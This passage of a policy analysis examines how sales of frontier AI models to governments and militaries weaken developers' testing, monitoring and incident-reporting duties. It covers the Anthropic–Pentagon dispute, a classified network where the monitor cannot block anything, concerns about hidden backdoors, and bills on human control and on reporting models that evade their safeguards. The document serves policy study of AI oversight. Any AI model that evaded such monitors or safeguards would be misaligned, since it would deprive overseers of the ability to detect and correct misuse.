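2. A developer can ask whether its model meets the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer can give the government up to 30 days of access before it releases the model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days.
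4. The developer can help choose those partners, whose early access is meant to improve the security of critical infrastructure.

The test and the framework were due by 1 August. The "covered" label is a warning that a model is capable enough to need special handling, not a certification that it is safe. The order gives developers no right to see the government's assessment or to challenge the label in court. The NSA is an awkward choice to run the process because it buys frontier models itself.

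### How purchasing could make the review compulsory

Tillipman argues that the review could become compulsory without a licensing law. An agency could make taking part a condition of winning a contract, or give participants a higher score. The higher score might have more effect at first, because suppliers would change their behaviour before anyone announced a requirement. Contractors could then demand the same from the companies whose models they build into their products.

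In two earlier programmes, rules for federal buyers became duties for their suppliers. FedRAMP began as OMB guidance on approving cloud services and became a practical condition for selling them to agencies, and Congress later wrote it into law. The Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors grew out of a 2010 executive order on handling sensitive information and is now a contract requirement.

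Developers also have a strong incentive to cooperate. Shortly before the June order, they had seen the Pentagon designate Anthropic a supply chain risk over a contract dispute. Within days of the order, OpenAI said it would give the government early access to its covered models, and Anthropic praised the order.

Tillipman is making a forecast and identifies no contract that already requires participation. The comparison with FedRAMP is also imperfect, because cloud suppliers could read the baseline they had to meet, while the standard for frontier models is classified. Tillipman accepts that the test questions should stay secret but wants CAISI to publish the standard, with the NSA supplying threat information in a confidential annex.

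A compulsory review would restore only some of the safety protections that a government sale can remove. It would bring in outside experts before release, which California's law does not require. But it would focus on cyberattacks, and the order, as Tillipman describes it, does not require the developer to fix the problems the experts find or to withhold a dangerous model. The process might not apply to a model that only one agency receives, since no release to other partners would follow.

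### Why contracts are too weak to govern military AI

In March 2026, during the dispute with Anthropic, Tillipman criticized the government for setting its rules for military AI through separate deals with suppliers. Tillipman calls this "regulation by contract" and considers it inadequate for surveillance, autonomous weapons and intelligence oversight. Unlike a statute, a contract does not go through public debate and binds only the parties that signed it. OpenAI negotiated its Pentagon deal in a few days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced changes to it on social media after a public backlash.

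A supplier's last resort, ending the contract, is also a poor remedy for misuse. It withdraws the technology from legitimate uses as well as harmful ones, and only after the misuse has happened. The military may keep using the technology anyway. The Washington Post reported that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

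Competition between suppliers weakens the terms further. Altman told OpenAI's staff that at least one other company, presumably xAI, would effectively offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

The best defence of regulation by contract is that Congress has set few limits on military AI, so a negotiated limit, such as OpenAI's limit on purchased data, is better than none. But the Pentagon can renegotiate such a limit whenever its bargaining position improves.

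Tillipman's two arguments are compatible because, in Tillipman's account, procurement is "highly effective at conscripting the market" that supplies the government but weak at limiting what the government does with the tools. Federal buyers could use contracts to make Halden test its model, protect the weights and report failures, and section 1513 begins to address security. But they have much less reason to sign terms that restrict their own conduct.

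## Effects on how frontier models are released and monitored

Developers often sell the same model to the public and to governments, so removing a duty from one sale does not always change how they test or release the model. Suppose Halden, the invented developer, sells one commercial model, unchanged, through four channels. In the California rows of the table, the customers are a federal civil agency, a city police force and the US military, each with a direct contract. In the EU rows, the customers are their European counterparts.

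| Duty | Public app | Civil agency | Police force | Classified military network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: follow the published framework | Yes | Yes, unless the contract conflicts | Yes | Yes, unless the contract conflicts |
| SB 53: publish a transparency report | Yes | The public report covers it | The public report covers it | The public report covers it |
| SB 53: report critical incidents | Yes | Yes, unless the contract forbids it | Yes | Yes, unless the contract forbids it, but Halden may never learn of them |
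| EU AI Act: test and secure the model, report serious incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably, though secrecy law may block reports |
| EU AI Act: duties for the finished system | Depends on the use | Depends on the use | Many uses are high-risk, with duties from December 2027 | None |
| Typical safety framework: test before release | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Typical safety framework: watch for misuse | Yes | Depends on who runs the servers | Depends on who runs the servers | Sometimes only the customer can |

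Halden must test this model because it also sells it to the public, so the military gets a tested model even if its contract doesn't require testing. The military sale mainly weakens monitoring for misuse and reporting of failures after delivery. The testing duties would also weaken if Halden retrained the model for the military or sold it only to governments.

Court records, contracts or company statements document some effects of these gaps. Others are inferred from the rules without a known case, and a few rest on guesses about motives.

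### What a developer can see on a classified network

Anthropic loses visibility into Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national security customers, after delivery. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out what Anthropic can and cannot do at that point, based on evidence that the government did not rebut. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes block it. Claude Gov has a limited monitor that gives prompts a risk score. This monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic can see neither the scores nor the prompts.

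Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that it can influence how its models work for the Pentagon only before deployment. It cannot alter a deployed model or shut it down. The deployed copy stays the same until the customer replaces it with a newly trained model.

Anthropic has much more control over its public models than over a copy of Claude Gov on the Pentagon's systems. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes how Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June after a government order to suspend foreigners' access to them. It could not disable the Pentagon's copy of Claude Gov. If Anthropic discovered a dangerous flaw in that copy, it could warn the Pentagon and offer a replacement, but the military would decide whether to keep using the old model in the meantime.

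A developer does not necessarily lose this control just because its model is used in secret. OpenAI says its own filters and cleared staff stay in place on classified networks. If that is true, it can see and block things that Anthropic could not, but outsiders have no evidence beyond the company's own statement.

A developer without technical access could still ask its customer questions, but Michael counted one such question against Anthropic when he called the company a supply chain risk. Other developers will probably be more careful about asking now, though none has said so publicly.

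The effect on incident reporting is also inferred, because there is no public case of a developer failing to report an incident that its military customer kept secret. But the inference is strong, since a developer that cannot see prompts or risk scores depends on its customer for information about incidents.

A late or missing report could also harm people outside the military. If the flaw is in the underlying commercial model, an incident on a classified network might be the first warning of a problem that affects every other customer.

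### Military uses in 2026

Anthropic says the Pentagon and other national security agencies use Claude for tasks including intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. According to Biddle, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude in its bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, despite Hegseth's ban on Anthropic. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the military says that humans make the final decisions and has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict, a phrase that does not identify a particular model.

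The military has since changed suppliers. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Michael as saying all work on Maven had moved to other models months earlier. Michael said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. His statements show that military staff use OpenAI's and xAI's models on Maven, but not that either model has helped choose a target.

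An American airstrike killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, according to Biddle. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike, he said he did not know. That answer is consistent with the court record, since Anthropic cannot see what military staff ask Claude to do.

No public investigation appears to have traced the school strike, or any other harm, to a safety duty that a developer avoided by selling to a government. An investigator would have to show that a model contributed to the harm, that the developer skipped a test or report, and that completing that step would have changed the outcome. It is not known whether the model was involved in the school strike.

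Applying SB 53 in full might not have helped either, because a badly chosen target in a war does not clearly fit any of the catastrophic risks the act covers. The missing protection may be one that no legislature has written yet. No harm has been traced to the gaps, but this is only weak evidence that they are harmless, because most of the information an investigator would need is secret.

### Tests and published results for government versions

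Anthropic's own reports document that Claude Gov received lighter alignment testing than the commercial model it came from. The court record shows that the Pentagon and the cloud providers also test a new version before the Pentagon approves it. They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, and only responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

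The Pentagon has its own assessment of the versions it uses but does not appear to publish the results. Outsiders can read Anthropic's brief audit of one version, but they cannot check whether it agrees with the Pentagon's assessment.

Even identifying which version an agency has can be difficult. In June 2025 Anthropic said that Claude Gov was available only in classified environments. Two months later, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, it agreed with the General Services Administration to supply Claude Gov to civilian agencies, Congress and the courts. The Department of Veterans Affairs called its version "Claude for Government", which may have been a different product. If so, the published results for Claude Gov do not cover the product that the department's staff were using.

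Developers have good reasons to build separate versions for government agencies, as commercial Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention showed. A developer that adapts a model for an agency can at least test the result. If the agency retrained an open model itself, the original developer might never see the new version.

The Pentagon might also want to change commercial models itself. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes tensions in late 2025 between the Pentagon and AI developers over intellectual property rights and permitted uses. If the Pentagon obtained the right to retrain a model and did so without the developer, the developer's test results would no longer describe the model in use. This concern is speculative, since no published contract shows the Pentagon retraining a frontier developer's closed model this way.

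The claim that government versions of OpenAI's and xAI's models undergo weaker public testing is an inference. Vincent reports that both companies' government-tuned models recently became available on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform. The article quotes officials' impressions of the platform, but these are not test results. One official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems, because GenAI.mil offered no way to build agents or connect the model to an email inbox.

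Those restrictions annoy users but also limit what a model can do without supervision. A government version that refuses less may be safer in practice than a public version with access to someone's email and files. This protection could soon disappear, because the GenAI.mil task force was already teaching sailors to build AI agents in July.

A developer that exaggerates how well it has tested a government version risks a penalty under SB 53. Business Law Today's *Show Me Your System Cards* notes that a developer can also face antifraud claims if it issues securities, though it can usually avoid both risks by staying silent.

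### Whether governments test and secure models better

Supporters of lighter duties for government sales can argue that government customers, above all the military, check a supplier more thoroughly than businesses do. The Anthropic case supports this. The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting the company before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. Claude also received the highest cloud security authorisations for unclassified government data, and users of Claude Gov need security clearances.

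This argument is strong when the danger comes from thieves or malicious strangers. A criminal can open a public chatbot account far more easily than they can get access to a classified network. An intelligence agency is also likely to protect a copy of the weights better than an ordinary company would. Some filters that make sense for the public may be unnecessary for vetted staff.

The argument is weaker for failures of the model itself. A clearance process checks people and buildings, and cloud authorisations mainly cover data protection. The Pentagon's evaluations come closer to testing for such failures, but a model can perform well on realistic tasks and still behave dangerously in a rare situation that no tester thought of. Developers know how they trained a model and can test it during training, before a customer receives it.

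Most of the public evidence about the Pentagon's testing comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the military could detect a hidden change. The Pentagon did not rebut this evidence, but Michael had warned in his memo that Claude was a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Unless he greatly overstated the risk of hidden changes, the Pentagon's tests cannot replace the developer's.

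The Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new models leaves little time for long evaluations. Government testing is a useful addition to a developer's own, and only the government can test models on some military tasks. However, the available evidence does not show that government testing covers the same risks as the developer's.

### Strong models for selected partners

Developers now offer some of their strongest models only to selected customers. Anthropic announced its Mythos model on 7 April as part of Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive cybersecurity. It briefed senior officials at several agencies before making the model available outside the company, and later gave government partners access. OpenAI also has restricted tiers for cybersecurity work, including GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* by RUSI, a British defence think tank. RUSI traces restricted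 release to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages.

Restricted release is well documented, but government buyers did not create it. Private companies also take part, and letting defenders repair their software before attackers get the same tool is a plausible safety reason for it. RUSI accepts that tiered access can be sensible. It mainly objects that nobody has agreed on who sets the tiers, what published criteria they should use, or how someone can challenge an exclusion.

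California's disclosure duties should cover most of these releases, because a model can count as deployed under SB 53 even if the public can't use it. A bank that repairs its own software with Mythos is using the model, so the developer must publish a transparency report. The exceptions for evaluations and conflicting federal contracts still apply.

Developers' duties under EU law depend on whether the model reaches the European market. Once a European customer has commercial access, the AI Office can demand documents and evaluate the model. RUSI contrasts these published powers with the classified threshold in the US executive order of June 2026, but reports that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because the office is a regulator.

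Anthropic's mandatory Risk Reports might also omit a model that only selected partners can use. This is an inference from the policy's wording, and the system card for Mythos 5 shows that the company has so far done more than that wording requires.

The concern that developers would restrict a strong model to governments to avoid disclosure is speculative. No such case is known, and a developer that did this would give up its commercial customers to avoid fairly modest paperwork. RUSI identifies a more realistic danger, which is that giving the government early access becomes an advantage in winning contracts. Without a shared standard, each developer has to negotiate access alone, and a company that fears losing government work has little power to refuse.

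The order that led Anthropic to disable two models in June shows how much pressure the government can apply outside a contract. RUSI reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. The government cited national security and disagreed with Anthropic about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it was difficult to block only foreign nationals.

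This was an export control and did not excuse Anthropic from any safety duty. But it gives developers another reason to stay on good terms with a government that is also an important customer. It also affects independent evaluators, some of whom work abroad and could suddenly lose access. RUSI expects evaluators to need more access as models become more capable, yet the EU's code of practice calls only for "appropriate access" and does not define it.

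### Competition for public contracts

The Pentagon has openly used competition to bargain for looser limits on use. At the February meeting with Amodei, Hegseth said the department had many other suppliers that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted the broader permission that Anthropic refused.

Google has changed most clearly over time. In 2018, staff protests led it to give up its work on Maven. Fortune (2026) reports that nearly 600 employees signed a letter this year against the classified deal, but Google's leaders did not give in.

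Suppliers have also loosened their general policies, though it is harder to prove that they did so to win contracts. OpenAI linked the end of its military ban to national security projects when it explained the change. Google dropped its weapons pledge five months before it signed its Pentagon agreement, but the timing only suggests a connection, since Google may not have had this contract in mind.

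Competition alone does not explain the terms, since it should have made each new deal at least as permissive as the last. xAI signed first and has published no limits, while the later OpenAI and Google agreements contain some. Differences in bargaining skill, public pressure and company values probably affected the terms too.

There is no good evidence that a developer has cut its tests for dangerous capabilities to win a public contract. Anthropic weakened its safety framework during its dispute with the Pentagon, but any link between the two is speculative, because the Pentagon was demanding wider permission to use Claude, which the new framework did not provide.

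Some suppliers have turned down work, or lost it because they kept limits on how their models could be used. Anthropic said that no "intimidation or punishment" would change its position on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and it lost its Pentagon business. Tom's Hardware reports that Google left a $100 million Pentagon competition to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review. Google still signed the classified agreement. Employees of two of Anthropic's competitors, OpenAI and Google, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity.

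These examples show that competition does not force every supplier to accept every request. But the Pentagon has made refusal less effective by buying from several suppliers, and it replaced Claude in most of its classified work in less than seven months. A developer that refuses a term can keep its own model out of a particular use, but the Pentagon will probably find another supplier fairly quickly.

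## Proposals for closing the gaps

Most reformers want Congress to set limits that bind the military whichever supplier it uses. Members of Congress introduced at least seven bills on military AI in 2026, several in response to the Anthropic dispute. None appears to have become law by early December. The bills would add duties for the Pentagon and its suppliers but leave the exclusions in state and EU law in place.

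### The 2027 defence bill

The most likely vehicle for these proposals is the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, describe this annual act as one of the few bills Congress treats as compulsory, so a proposal attached to it has a much better chance of passing than a standalone bill.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defense bill on 10 June and included rules on autonomous weapons and military AI. Most of these rules come from a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The draft went to the full Senate on 15 June as *S. 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The House passed its own version in July by four votes (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion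 defense bill*, 2026).

In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft. The two chambers must agree on one text and do not appear to have done so yet. Any bill Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

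| Vehicle | Main proposal | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Senate defence bill | Human control of autonomous weapons, limits on surveillance, a record of AI failures | Through committee; no sign of a final act |
| House defence bill | A programme for reporting AI incidents, in the May draft | Passed the House 216–212 in July |
| Coons–Reed bill | Human control, testing, faster adoption of AI | Mostly absorbed into the Senate defence bill |
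| Gillibrand bill | Bans on some uses, senior approval for others, incident reports | In committee since 2 June |
| Schiff bill | Limits on AI in lethal strikes and surveillance | Introduced 8 June |
| Beyer–Barrett bill | Human oversight of AI weapons | Before the House since July |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Security and incident reports from large AI contractors | Before the Senate since October |
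| Liccardo amendment | No blacklisting of suppliers that refuse risky uses | Failed in committee, 16–25, in March |

### Limits on what the military may do

If Congress banned a use, the ban would apply to every "any lawful use" contract at once, without renegotiation. *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from the AI policy group ARI, argues for a statute instead of a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite on its own.

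The Senate committee's text would require that operators be able to supervise and stop an autonomous system, and that the system keep records of how it selected targets. It would write the review process in Directive 3000.09 into law and bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the text would also ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States.

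That last ban would probably settle one of the disputes over OpenAI's contract. It is much harder to argue that the mosque search Brad Carson imagined is not profiling than that it is not "monitoring". But these rules cover only the military, so the FBI or ICE could still run such a search. The Arms Control Association also finds the committee's surveillance wording less specific than that of rival Democratic bills.

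The committee's rules on weapons are looser than they first appear because they keep the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", though they add detail. The Coons–Reed bill would require human oversight and a manual override only until a system reaches "a reliability threshold", according to Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026). It would sort systems into two tiers of risk, according to the *RAIDA One Pager* (2026) from Senator Coons's office, and would direct the Pentagon to use AI as widely as practicable.

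Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *S. 4656* (U.S. Senate, 2026) goes further. It would ban AI from choosing nuclear targets or launching nuclear weapons, and would generally ban autonomous weapons, with exceptions for purposes such as missile interception. According to her office's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026 Section-by-Section Analysis* (2026), the Pentagon could field any other autonomous weapon only if Congress passed a joint resolution permitting it, and the permission would last three years.

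Two other bills are narrower. Senator Adam Schiff's bill deals with lethal strikes and surveillance (Miami Herald, *Sen. Schiff introduces bill to restrict Defense Department's use of AI*). The bipartisan Beyer–Barrett bill would write human oversight requirements into law (Axios, *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, 2026).

Statutory bans change too slowly to keep up with a war. A commander who needed a new kind of autonomous weapon under Gillibrand's bill would have to wait for both chambers and the President to act, perhaps while an enemy was already using one. This is a serious objection to a general ban on autonomous weapons. It is a weak objection to the nuclear launch rule, since official US policy already keeps that decision with humans, or to a ban on profiling Americans, which would hardly affect a commander abroad.

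### Terms that no agency can bargain away

Congress could set minimum terms for every purchase, because limits on use do not require anyone to test a model or protect its weights. Gillibrand's bill would require realistic testing, a legal review, logging and continuous monitoring for "high-consequence" uses, which include lethal targeting and cyber operations. An Under Secretary of Defense or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to approve each of these uses in writing. The Pentagon would have 180 days to change its procurement rules.

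Changing those rules might not be enough, because they do not govern "other transaction" agreements. A minimum term would also have to cover those agreements and bind both integrators such as Palantir and the developers that supply them. Otherwise the parties could avoid the term by choosing a different kind of contract.

Small secret projects are another likely gap. The 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but Basumallik and colleagues point out that this covers only systems with at least 500 users a year. They want Congress to ask how the Pentagon will assess smaller systems, and perhaps to require standards for them. If only 40 people at an Army laboratory used the biodefence model from Halden, the invented developer, it would not count as a major system, although it could be one of the most dangerous the Pentagon owns.

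The main drawback of mandatory tests is delay, since a long list would make the Pentagon miss its 30-day target for adopting new models. A minimum limited to weight security and the tests developers already run on commercial models would cause less delay, because it would add real work mainly for versions that only the government receives.

### Incident reports inside the classified world

Three proposals would create a route inside the Pentagon for incident reports that a contract or a classified network might otherwise block.

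The newest proposal is the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, from Republican Jim Banks and Gillibrand. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), it would apply to companies that have Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more and meet other conditions. They would have 72 hours to report the theft of model weights or a similar incident, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour. They would also have to disclose who can access the weights and whether a model has ever evaded its safeguards, and certify at least every 90 days that this information is still accurate.

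The threshold spares small companies the paperwork, but it could exclude a developer whose model reaches the military through an integrator's contract. The seven-day period begins only when the company discovers that a problem is "material", which leaves it some discretion. A developer also still can't report what its customer hides from it.

The House proposal deals better with hidden incidents, because it would also take reports from the people who use the model. A subcommittee's May 2026 draft would let soldiers, civilian staff and contractors at any level make protected disclosures, with procedures for classified material. The law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) warns that the protection is weak, since the draft bars adverse contract action only if the report is the sole reason for it. It is unclear how much of this draft remained in the bill the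 House passed.

Wiley also objects that developers who must report every weakness widely may hesitate to share unfinished models with the government, which would then see them later. The draft makes this more likely by defining an incident so broadly that it includes any material drop in performance. A narrower definition would help, and so would exempting early test versions from all reporting except of theft and loss of control.

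All three proposals send reports first to the Pentagon, which is also the customer. Gillibrand's own bill also requires the department to tell Congress within seven days. Congress could go further and require copies to be sent to an inspector general, or to cleared specialists at the Commerce Department's testing centre. Few people have both a security clearance and expertise in frontier models, and a central file of flaws in military AI would be a valuable target for foreign spies. Both are reasons to keep the number of recipients small, but at least one recipient should be outside the chain of command that bought the model.

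### How the Navy oversees its reactors

The US Navy runs its nuclear reactors without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the civilian agency that licenses power stations, but it still has a safety duty. Executive Order 12344, which President Reagan signed in 1982 and Congress later put into statute, makes one director responsible for naval reactors from design to disposal. The director normally serves for eight years, holds posts in both the Navy and the Department of Energy, and sets and enforces standards that protect crews and the public. The programme has also asked the commission to review new reactor designs, although the commission cannot block them.

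Military AI could have a similar office, perhaps run jointly by the Pentagon and the Commerce Department. Its staff would have the clearances to read classified usage logs and the authority to halt a deployment. A long term of office would make it harder to remove a director for giving unwelcome advice.

The comparison with naval reactors has limits. The Navy orders reactors for its own ships and controls all of them, whereas a developer sells much the same model to millions of people and replaces it within months. The AI office could not supervise the whole life of a commercial model, so civilian duties would still have to cover its training and public release. The Navy's arrangement is also not fully independent, because the director is an admiral.

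Independent testing also requires funding. The Senate committee wants the Pentagon's operational test office to check that autonomous systems work against realistic opponents, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

### Making contract terms and waivers public

Several senators have asked the Pentagon and AI suppliers what the contracts contain. On 23 March, Warren asked Hegseth for the full contract wording offered to OpenAI and Anthropic, and whether the Pentagon had drafted plans to use the Defense Production Act against any AI developer. She also asked how the Pentagon checks AI-generated targeting information. Two days later, Senator Warner's office (2026) released letters from Mark Warner and five other Democrats to suppliers including OpenAI, Amazon and xAI. The six Democrats asked whether engineers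 with security clearances who see misuse can alert executives without clearances, and whether the contracts limit what a company may tell Congress.

The deadlines for both sets of answers passed in April, and no replies appear to be public. An individual senator can't compel an answer. A committee can issue a subpoena, but a statute requiring publication would apply no matter who controlled the committee.

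Waivers would be the easiest place to start. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Pentagon must notify Congress within 30 days of waiving a review of an autonomous weapon. The notice must be unclassified and explain the reasons for the waiver, with any classified details in an annex. Publishing the main notice would therefore add little burden.

Publishing contracts is harder, because terms that describe a mission or a technical limit could help an enemy. Clauses on permitted uses, filters and incident reports rarely reveal such details, and OpenAI has already published some of its own. Publication can also weaken safety terms, because suppliers can then lobby against them together, as they did with the GSA's draft clause. Publication would still let legislators see which protections a company had given up.

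### Suppliers that keep their restrictions

In March, Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman, offered an amendment to the Defense Production Act that would have stopped agencies from blacklisting firms for refusing to deploy high-risk technology where it could harm US citizens. Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026) reports that the House Financial Services Committee rejected it. Senator Coons criticised threats against AI companies when he introduced his bill, but the main provisions listed in his office's *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026) would not prevent another designation.

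The need for a statute has grown since September, when the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, a label officials more typically give to companies with suspected ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Warner and his colleagues also argue that allied governments may hesitate to buy American AI if the Pentagon can punish its suppliers this way.

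A badly drafted protection for developers could force the military to keep a supplier it has good reason to distrust. To avoid this, Congress could leave the Pentagon free to end a contract but allow a supply chain designation only for covert or hostile conduct. Judge Henderson read the existing law in roughly this way in her dissent. A developer could then lose the sale over a restriction it had published in advance, but other companies could still use its technology in their products. The change would not guarantee that safety terms stay in contracts, so it would work best alongside minimum terms that every supplier must meet.

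### Rewriting the exclusions or keeping them

California could limit its contract-conflict clause to classified information. The EU could add a sentence to Article 2(3) confirming that the duties for general-purpose models continue when the customer is an army. Both changes would exempt particular uses or secrets without exempting the developer or its model. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act omits California's clause. Kelley (2026) reported in August that one congressman wanted a committee to take the bill up in September (*Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

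Europe has no comparable bill. The European Parliament has called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons since 2018, but its resolutions are not binding, and the Commission does not appear to have proposed any law on military AI. Besliu reports that Aljosa Ajanovic of EDRi wants prohibitions, oversight and human rights protections for military and security systems themselves. Emanuele Gambula of Lexify replies that national sovereignty rules out American-style central supervision. He suggests that governments use existing European defence standards and cooperation commitments as a shared baseline, with each state making the final decision. That would be cheap and politically realistic, but a government could ignore the baseline.

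There is a good case for leaving the exclusions as they are. Armed forces do things that civilian safety law exists to prevent, so a general statute would either obstruct them or need so many exceptions that it protected nobody. A civilian regulator with files on an army's models would be another target for spies. Elected legislators chose these exclusions knowingly, and separate military rules, like the EU's data protection rules for police, can suit the work better than a civilian law extended to cover it. Since developers already test the models they sell to the public, removing the exclusions might also improve safety less than critics hope.

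These arguments are persuasive for decisions about use, the main focus of the bills in Congress, but weaker for duties that a developer can perform in its own laboratory before delivery. The real conflict is over models that a developer trains or retrains exclusively for one army. Defenders of the exclusions would leave such models entirely to the army, so their case depends on an independent military safety office. The United States has such an office for reactors but not yet for AI.
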